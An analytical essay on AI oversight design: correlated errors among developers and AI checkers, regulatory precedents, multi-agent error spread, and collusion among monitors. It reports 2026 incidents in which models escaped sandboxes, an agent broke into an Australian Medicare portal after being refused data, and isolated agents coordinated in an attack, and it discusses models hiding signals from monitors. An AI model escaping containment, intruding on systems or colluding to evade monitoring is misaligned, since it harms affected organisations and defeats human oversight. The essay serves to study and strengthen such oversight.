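If ten AI developers can each build a certain dangerous system, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. To bring that down to 5 per cent, each developer would need to reduce its own chance of error to about 0.5 per cent. If all ten face the same decision with each new generation of models, and each still has a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong release over five generations is 92 per cent.

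If every release also needs approval from an outside reviewer who wrongly approves 5 per cent of dangerous systems, each developer's chance of a wrong release falls to 0.25 per cent, and the chance that at least one of ten developers makes one falls from 40 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The developers can keep their separate designs under this rule, but they give up the right to release a system on their own judgement.

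Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent. If all ten developers relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistakes, and the chance of a wrong release would be 5 per cent instead of 40. But a reviewer who also relied on that test would catch none of those mistakes. It is therefore more important for a reviewer to use a different test than for an additional developer to do so.

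### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticized the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) wrote that the steam engine could not have met that requirement. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people learn from the early failures. A society that allows fewer trials has fewer mistakes to learn from, so more of its errors remain uncorrected.

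Wildavsky also thought looking ahead was less useful than it seemed. The harms that might happen vastly outnumber those that have, and ruling them out one by one is very expensive. Small producers can't afford it, so the work passes to a few large organisations. Surprises may then be rarer, but he expected each one to be worse. Everyone would respond the same way, the response would probably be "as wrong as it is late", and society would already have spent the resources it needed for recovery.

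Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience, and defined resilience as the ability to overcome difficulties after they occur. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988), as quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, described anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind". He still saw some use for it. In the letter, he wanted people to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they arose. Routledge, the book's publisher, also notes his view that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

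Wildavsky used energy as his example of how resilience works. A country with several sources of power can switch if one of them fails, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. His principle therefore supports distributed design only where the parts really differ, so products that all run on the same few AI models would not qualify.

Resilience also depends on still having the means to respond after a mistake. Wildavsky parodied the refusal of all risk by comparing it to a gangster's warning that "your first mistake will be your last". MIRI holds that the warning is literally true of superintelligence. If MIRI is right, superintelligence would fall under Wildavsky's own exception for the most dangerous evils, so his argument can't settle whether AI belongs in that category.

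He also relied on later generations being richer and better informed than the one that made the mistake. This applies less to AI, because mostly the same people will be in charge of dealing with next year's AI, with only one more year of experience.

### How regulators made errors affordable

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene splicing, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They had assumed that regulators had done their job badly, and were surprised by how sensible many of the methods were.

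They concluded that ordinary trial and error works only if mistakes are mild enough to bear and clear information about them arrives fairly quickly. Pesticides barely met these conditions. Soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists confirmed the cause by netting a tree with bees inside and spraying it as usual. By the 1890s, advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchard owners soon complied because they needed the bees.

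Other effects took much longer to appear. By the 1920s, the soil of some orchards held more than forty times the natural amount of arsenic, and young trees struggled to grow there. Persuasive evidence against DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. The damage built up slowly enough for regulators and farmers to learn from it and eventually move to chemicals that break down faster. Morone and Woodhouse judged that most Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two before.

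Nuclear engineers could not wait to learn from a disaster, and they knew they could not avoid every mistake. So they designed reactors to withstand mistakes, with spare systems, wide safety margins, and a containment building strong enough for the worst accident they considered credible. From 1966, the emphasis moved to preventing the core from melting, because reactors had become too large for anyone to be sure that containment would hold. At Three Mile Island, the equipment, the operators and the managers all failed in some way, yet the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was under 1 per cent of their annual dose from natural sources.

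Gene splicing came closest to the method that Morone and Woodhouse recommend. In the mid-1970s biologists feared that moving genes between organisms might create a new epidemic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, took these steps:

1. It prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the others. Laboratories had to use physical barriers, and organisms unlikely to establish themselves outside.
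2. Researchers deliberately tested the worst cases, starting with the bacterium that most laboratories used.
3. As the results came back reassuring, the NIH relaxed its rules a little at a time. It eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

The NIH would have tightened the rules if the tests had gone badly, as nuclear regulators did after Three Mile Island. A central body limited the damage any mistake could do, and many laboratories then made their own mistakes within those limits. AI developers could likewise start by running a new model without internet access, then test what it does when it has an opportunity to misbehave, and extend its permissions in stages.

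The main difficulty with this precedent is that gene splicing was unusually easy to contain and test. Biologists could try a worst case in a sealed room, whereas deliberately melting down one reactor would reveal little about the many other ways a core can melt. AI models are hard to test for the same reason, since they can misbehave in more ways than anyone can try. An advanced AI could also look for flaws in its containment, which bacteria don't do.

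Global warming was the least encouraging of the five cases. Nobody could contain or realistically simulate it, and by 1988 no country had done more than study it, because wealthy societies depended on burning fuel. Morone and Woodhouse also doubted that countries would cooperate to protect the ozone layer, though governments had signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later phased out nearly all the chemicals responsible. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, so refrigerators could work without them. AI that ran much of the economy would be more like fuel than like those chemicals, and governments would find it hard to withdraw.

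The study covers only unintended harm from civilian technology in one country, and Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that luck might explain part of the record. A later legal article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds that regulators have tended to do better where people understand how a technology causes harm, even if the technology is new. This pattern suggests regulators will do worse with AI, because developers can't yet read what a model has learned.

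### Whether institutions can keep up

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, accepts that markets and governments would make AI safe given enough time, but doubts that they will have it. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per kilometre travelled took fifty years to fall by a factor of roughly a hundred. Barak suggests that AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Aviation safety is also simple to measure, since an aircraft either lands safely or doesn't, whereas general AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can use it.

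The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because airlines keep aircraft for decades, while a developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight. But Barak also gives a software example, MD5, which is a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996, practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020. As with the Internet's security repairs, the slow part was getting everyone to adopt the replacement.

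Barak would put more effort into detection, because an attacker needs to get past a model's refusals only once but must evade detection on every request. He would also devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety throughout, instead of hoping to catch up later. He thinks existing institutions are too slow, but he doesn't conclude that anyone could write a master design, because he expects no single brilliant solution.

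Institutions have even less time than he thinks if AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI ability. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and a September 2026 update put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So progress sped up once and has been fairly steady since.

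Even when AI improves at a steady rate, its capabilities can change substantially before new legal duties take effect. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by about 27 points between September 2026 and August 2028, when the last of the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the speed of the company's progress. It also said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. These findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly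 to double the speed. The share rose from under 1 per cent to 26 in six months, so the absence of a doubling by September is weak evidence about whether one will happen in the following year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a more urgent conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry", and called for developers to coordinate their pace. His claim conflicts with his company's figures less than it seems to, since a feedback loop can begin well before it produces any doubling. The measurements so far are more consistent with steady progress. But an index records an acceleration only after new models come out, and by then regulators would have lost some of the time they were counting on. Rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain ability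 would handle this better than rules tied to a fixed date.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers showed in 2026 that they could pause training to fix problems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. That month, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

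OpenAI soon had to stop again, after one of its research models used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, blocked their internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October.

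In this case, incremental design worked much as its supporters describe. After a fault appeared, the developer stopped, looked for similar faults and quickly repaired them. The case also counts against the prediction that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop, at least for a few weeks. It doesn't show whether a company would pause for a year while its rivals continued.

The pauses also show that a repair can miss a lot. Another model got out within weeks of the August pause. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

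One of the flaws OpenAI's agents found, in the widely used data compression program Brotli, could let an attacker run his own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they didn't release a new version at the time, so users went without the fix for months.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

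The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is useful for examining every stage of correction, from the first sign of trouble to the repair. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to access non-public data at one Australian health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

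Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
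| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials have been told | 92 |

(Some reports date the breach to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States.)

Detecting the breach took longest. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of training and test runs, after its agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. Services Australia had not noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email.

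OpenAI then chose to wait 29 days before telling those affected. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. When it did write, it used an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff then took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness. The technical work was therefore quick, and most of the delay came from not knowing about the problem and not telling those affected.

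Delays of this kind are the easiest to shorten, and OpenAI has shortened them. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for forbidden contact with the internet. When an agent hacked a system in New South Wales, OpenAI alerted the state government within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon also told the hearing OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Such a rule, if already in force, could have prevented most of those 29 days of delay.

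Searching old records is expensive. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which uses about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. At that rate, a year would cost over $180 million. A company of OpenAI's size can afford this, but a small developer could not, and one that had kept no logs would have nothing to search.

### From small failures to large ones

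By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and people were repairing the damage. Supporters of incremental design see this as an example of learning from mistakes, because the failures were local, each revealed something, and the controls improved within months. Real-time alarms and quick reporting would also help against a more serious breach, at least in its early stages.

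Even taken at face value, the number of harmless failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If every such incident had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe, a hundred incidents without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance above about 3 per cent. A chance of 1 per cent would still be possible, and it would be intolerable if agents caused a few hundred more incidents a year. The chance is also unlikely to stay the same as the agents become more capable.

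The Medicare breach did little damage because the agent was looking for statistics on medical spending. No control at Services Australia limited what it took, and nobody there knew about the intrusion for 84 days. An agent with the same access and a more harmful aim might have done more damage in that time. Judging the security failure by its results would repeat NASA's mistake of treating foam strikes as routine because none had yet destroyed a shuttle.

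OpenAI found the known failures in its own logs, so the list leaves out anything that a less careful developer did not record, and anything an agent did through a monitoring gap like the one METR and Redwood discovered. Incremental design handles hidden faults worst, and they are also the least likely to appear in a count of repaired failures.

Above all, OpenAI could make these repairs because it could still read its agents' records and stop their training. MIRI's argument concerns a system that could prevent both. Successful repairs on weaker systems give developers practice and are good evidence that they can learn while they keep that control, but poor evidence about what would happen after they lost it. The gene-splicing method limits the damage first and relaxes the limits only as tests allow, so the case for it is strongest for the systems most likely to take that control away.

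## Whether many AI systems check each other or fail together

People can't read everything that thousands of AI agents do, so in a distributed design other AI systems would have to do most of the checking. Adding checkers helps only if they miss different faults. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, ten evaluators who must all approve a project let through almost no bad ones, but only if their mistakes are unrelated.

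### When checkers share a weakness

Suppose three AI systems check every action that an agent proposes, and any one of them can stop it. Each misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of dangerous actions get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that 30 per cent of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in the data used to train all three. That cause alone makes them all miss 3 per cent of dangerous actions, so about thirty times as many get through as when the misses were independent.

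Engineers call this common-cause failure. The share of a component's failures that have a common cause is its beta factor, a measure that goes back to the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default way to model such failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. If each of n checkers misses a fault with probability p, and β is the beta factor, the chance that they all miss it is

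βp + (1 − βp) × ((p − βp) / (1 − βp))^n

Extra checkers shrink the second term but leave the first as it was. With p at 10 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Misses with a common cause | 2 checkers | 3 checkers | 10 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Going from three checkers to ten barely helps when 30 per cent of their misses have a common cause. Two checkers that share 1 per cent of their misses do better than ten that share 30 per cent. The same problem applies to the ten evaluators, each of which approves 20 per cent of bad projects. If 30 per cent of those errors had a common cause, the ten together would approve about 6 per cent of bad projects instead of 0.00001 per cent.

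The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats either every checker or none, whereas a real cause might defeat two out of three. It also doesn't provide the beta factor for AI systems. Finding that requires measuring how often their errors coincide.

Separate development does not make errors independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites this result in proposing the use of the beta factor when grading audits of AI agents, since an auditor may run on the same kind of model as the agent it audits.

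Layers of different safeguards can fail together, just as groups of similar checkers can. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that developers should combine several alignment techniques because no single one is dependable enough. This works only if the techniques fail for unrelated reasons, and the same is true of the four layers of defence that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agent markets.

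### How often language models make the same mistake

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine language models overlapped. The models came from seven families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

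A standard formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If k voters have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent voters. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, which here is about 2.6. Even an unlimited number of models with this much overlap would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

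All nine models were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened with fewer than one pair. Unanimous agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time, rather than the 99.99 per cent expected from independent errors.

Some of these "errors" may be disagreements about ambiguous sentences, since the answer key is only what most annotators thought. Language models might share a reading that differs from the usual human one without being wrong in any important sense. Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by annotator disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall, but that doesn't rule out a shared reading. The overlap would still matter to anyone who relied on the models to judge as people do.

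Studies of other questions also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models judging other models' answers were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone.

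As AI models improve, they may become less likely to catch the mistakes that other models still make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they came from the same company, and also if both were accurate. But accurate models make fewer mistakes, so they may still fail together less often overall.

Errors don't always coincide, however. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) had three models read hazard warnings from a European chemicals database and kept each warning that a majority reported. On substances with several warnings, the weakest model failed in 30 of 70 runs and the middle one in 7 of 69. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed together in about three runs, and the vote would have failed with them. It failed only once. But the test covered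 only nine substances, and every failure of the middle model involved the same one. Voting was also no better than using the best model alone, which never failed.

Tunctürk and colleagues also include the voting program itself in their calculation. If v is the chance that the program fails and m the chance that at least two of the three models do, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) × m

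Adding more models cannot bring the system's failure rate below v, the failure rate of the voting program. By one calculation, a voting program that failed 5 per cent of the time would cancel most of the vote's advantage over the middle model. A distributed group of checkers can thus depend on one central part, even if nobody thinks of that part as in charge.

### Votes and vetoes

Shared errors do more damage when the majority decides than when a single dissenting model can trigger a review. In the Colombian study, the majority of the fifteen models was often wrong, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If every disagreement had gone to a competent lawyer, few wrong answers would have escaped review.

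In Kohli's results, a majority vote got 280 of the 1,000 items wrong. All the models chose the same wrong answer on only 29, so a rule that sent every disagreement to people could have avoided about nine-tenths of the errors. But people would have had to examine 681 items, because the models agreed on only 319.

This might be worth doing for rare, dangerous actions. For ordinary work, it would remove most of the savings from using AI, and people who review hundreds of cases a day may start to approve them without looking closely.

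### Teams of agents

Checkers in these studies answered the same question separately. Agents that divide up a task also use each other's work, so one agent's mistake can become another's starting point. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- *Independent* agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
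- In a *centralised* team, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralised* team, agents debate with each other until they reach a consensus.
- A *hybrid* team has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to each other.

They tested these arrangements with up to nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. Every configuration had about the same reasoning budget, so a team could not score higher simply by using more computing power.

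The results depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams succeeded at 63.1 per cent of the financial analysis tasks, compared with 34.9 per cent for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. One agent could study a company's filings while another followed the news. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, the success rate fell from 56.8 per cent for a single agent to 17.0 per cent for teams of independent agents, a relative loss of 70.0 per cent. Making an object in the game can take just three steps in a fixed order, and teams wasted their budget dividing those steps among agents. Across all the benchmarks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent on average.

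Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, relative to a single agent. Independent agents could not have failed 17 times as many tasks, because a single agent already failed more than half of them. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

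Single agents, centralised teams and decentralised teams had similar average success rates, at 46.6, 46.3 and 47.7 per cent. Only the independent agents did clearly worse, at 37.0 per cent. These agents did not communicate, but nobody compared their answers either, so their result is poor evidence against independent checkers. The teams whose members checked each other's work, with or without a coordinator, made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The experiment is therefore better evidence for checking than for central control.

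Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a configuration would perform. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in success among configurations held out from fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. In the full model, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success after controlling for the other variables. The model was more useful for ranking the arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87 per cent of the held-out configurations.

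The best-supported finding is that teams of agents tend to help less when a single agent already does well, and tend to hurt performance once that agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and later models exceed 45 per cent on more tasks. Performance alone will therefore give developers less reason to use several agents, though they might still want a second one for safety.

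### Hubs and meshes

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that central coordination limits the spread of errors. Xie, Zhu and colleagues planted a false statement in one agent and counted how many others came to rely on it. In one experiment, they used teams of five and replaced the false statement with a harmless codeword. They estimated that in each round, an agent had a 67 per cent chance of picking up the codeword from a given neighbour in a hub, where everything passes through one agent, and a 37 per cent chance in a mesh, where every agent hears every other.

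The final results differed much less, because each agent in a mesh hears from four others at once. After five rounds, the codeword had reached every agent in the hub arrangement and 98 per cent of those in the mesh. Xie and colleagues also tested six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, the false statement eventually reached every agent, even in teams with a reviewer. The reviewers were reading documents that already contained the error, so they shared a source of error with the agents they were checking.

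Where the error starts matters far more. When Xie and colleagues planted a falsehood in the coordinating agent of two frameworks with a hub, it reached every agent. When they planted it in one of the workers, it reached 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. A coordinator can stop a worker's error before the other workers see it, but the coordinator's own errors go to all of them.

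Both findings can be true. Kim and colleagues mostly measured errors that arose anywhere in a team during ordinary work, and a coordinator had a chance to catch those its workers made. Xie and colleagues found the worst results when the error began with the coordinator. Kim's team also counted extra work and failed tasks, while Xie's counted how many agents accepted a particular falsehood.

If errors were equally likely to start with any of the four agents in those two hub frameworks, they would reach an average of about 32 per cent of agents in one and 37 per cent in the other. Both figures are far lower than in the mesh frameworks, where the planted error reached every agent. But an attacker who could reach the coordinator would start there, and the error would then spread to every agent, as in a mesh. Critics of a master design fear this kind of single point of failure. The figures suggest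 using a hub to contain workers' mistakes and protecting the coordinator with checks that do not rely on its own account of the facts.

Errors also become harder to correct with time. When Xie and colleagues interrupted an error at the second step, it had affected one round of work on average, but by the sixth step it had affected nearly four. By then other agents had written plans and code that fitted the false statement, so a correction contradicted that work too.

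All these experiments measure errors in tasks, not conflicts between aims. Xie and colleagues added outside attackers in some tests, but the agents were still trying to do their assigned work. The results therefore can't show whether a group of agents would restrain or join a member that was working against people.

### When agents cooperate too well

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, their goals differ and they harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them to compete or to check each other. Distributed control is most vulnerable to collusion, because a system that should report another's fault helps hide it.

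Agents can collude without being told to. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on language models soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected these prices. The agents were acting on their owners' instructions to pursue profit, but the result shows that separate owners and competing interests are not enough to prevent collusion.

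METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had coordinated during the July attack on Hugging Face.

Drexler hopes to prevent collusion by giving a planner and its critic opposed tasks. That could work if training gives them different goals, but a developer who uses one model for both roles relies on a short instruction to make their goals differ. Copies of a model may not need to exchange messages to collude. If one copy would overlook a certain kind of action, another copy in a similar position probably would too.

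Collusion also makes the beta factor misleading. Suppose a developer tests two systems on ordinary coding mistakes and finds that they share 10 per cent of their misses. If the systems colluded to hide sabotage, they would share nearly all their misses in the cases where a miss did the most harm, and tests on ordinary mistakes would not reveal this.

*Who Audits Whom* summarises research on using one AI model to monitor another. A monitor that is a copy of the model it checks becomes less effective when the two collude, but researchers have found several ways to improve monitoring. One is to have another system paraphrase the first model's output, which can destroy a hidden signal to the monitor. Another is to run the first model again and compare the results. Developers can also plant known violations to see whether the monitor reports them, though this works only if the monitor can't tell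 them from real ones.

Another option is a weaker model that developers trust not to collude. It will be less able to interpret what a stronger model does, and the gap may grow as the strongest models improve. Developers then have to choose between a weaker monitor that may miss a problem and a stronger one that may detect it but not report it.

### What independence costs

A less accurate checker can be a more useful addition than a more accurate one if its mistakes differ from those of the checkers already in use, so test scores alone are not enough to choose one. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and that 30 per cent of those misses have a shared cause while the rest are independent. About 3.5 per cent of dangerous actions then get past both. Adding a third checker of the same kind reduces this to 3.0 per cent. Adding one that misses 30 per cent of dangerous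 actions, but independently of the others, reduces it to about 1.1 per cent.

Buying from another company isn't enough to get such a checker. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) suggests assuming that AI checkers will fail together if they share a model family, a set of instructions or a source of documents, unless tests show otherwise. Even models from different families may have learned from the same data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures shared errors directly, by asking models the same questions five times each and counting how often two of them give the same wrong answer. An overseer could run the same test on the kinds of fault that matter most, and repeat it whenever a developer updates a model.

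Mixing models can reduce performance. In tests by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams that combined strong and weak models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams of only strong models. Mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher, but mostly because of their stronger members. A firm that wants varied checkers would do better to keep them out of the team that does the work.

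Checkers can also work from different information. A reviewer who reads the original documents may catch errors that a coordinator's summary would pass on, but must repeat much of the work. Some checks don't use a language model. A program can test whether code runs or whether a payment exceeds a limit, and it will not repeat a model's errors of judgment. Such checks work only for rules that somebody can state exactly, so they would miss most kinds of bad advice.

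People are the most obvious source of judgement that differs from the models'. By Kohli's measure, human annotators counted as 5.8 independent votes on the test where the nine models counted as 2.2. But people are slow and expensive, and they lose some of their independence if they see the AI's verdict before forming their own.

A checker needs to be able to block errors as well as detect them. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits agents' messages into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends false ones back for correction. When the program could detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1 per cent of runs avoided the planted error, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. Detection alone still used nearly five times as much text processing.

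With blocking, the program was much more effective. The table compares it with simply having agents review their own work.

| Method | Runs that avoided the error | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Program, lightest checking | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Program, strictest checking | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and developers usually pay by the token. The lightest checking provided most of the benefit with about two-thirds more tokens, while the strictest used more than four times as many as self-review. The results may overstate how well the method works, because Xie and colleagues gave it their own database of facts for the tasks, and few businesses would have one as complete. Every message also goes through this central program, so a false entry among its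 confirmed claims would mislead the whole team.

More checking does not always improve results. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) added agents that test and approve solutions to computing tasks. Costs rose roughly in proportion to team size, but success peaked at five agents and fell at seven, partly because the larger team ran out of time. The extra agents helped only if the underlying model was good enough.

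Competition gives developers little reason to pay for checkers that are independent of the models they check. A firm that buys the best model for its agents will often want the same model for its checkers, and so will its rivals. If they all fail together, the harm falls partly on other people, as it did when network operators left their routes unsecured. The firm may not know that the auditing service it hired runs on the model it is auditing. A rule that made AI suppliers disclose their underlying models would cost little and could leave everyone free to choose their own. But someone would still have to survey the whole market to see how many of its checks depend on the same few models, and no individual buyer could do that.
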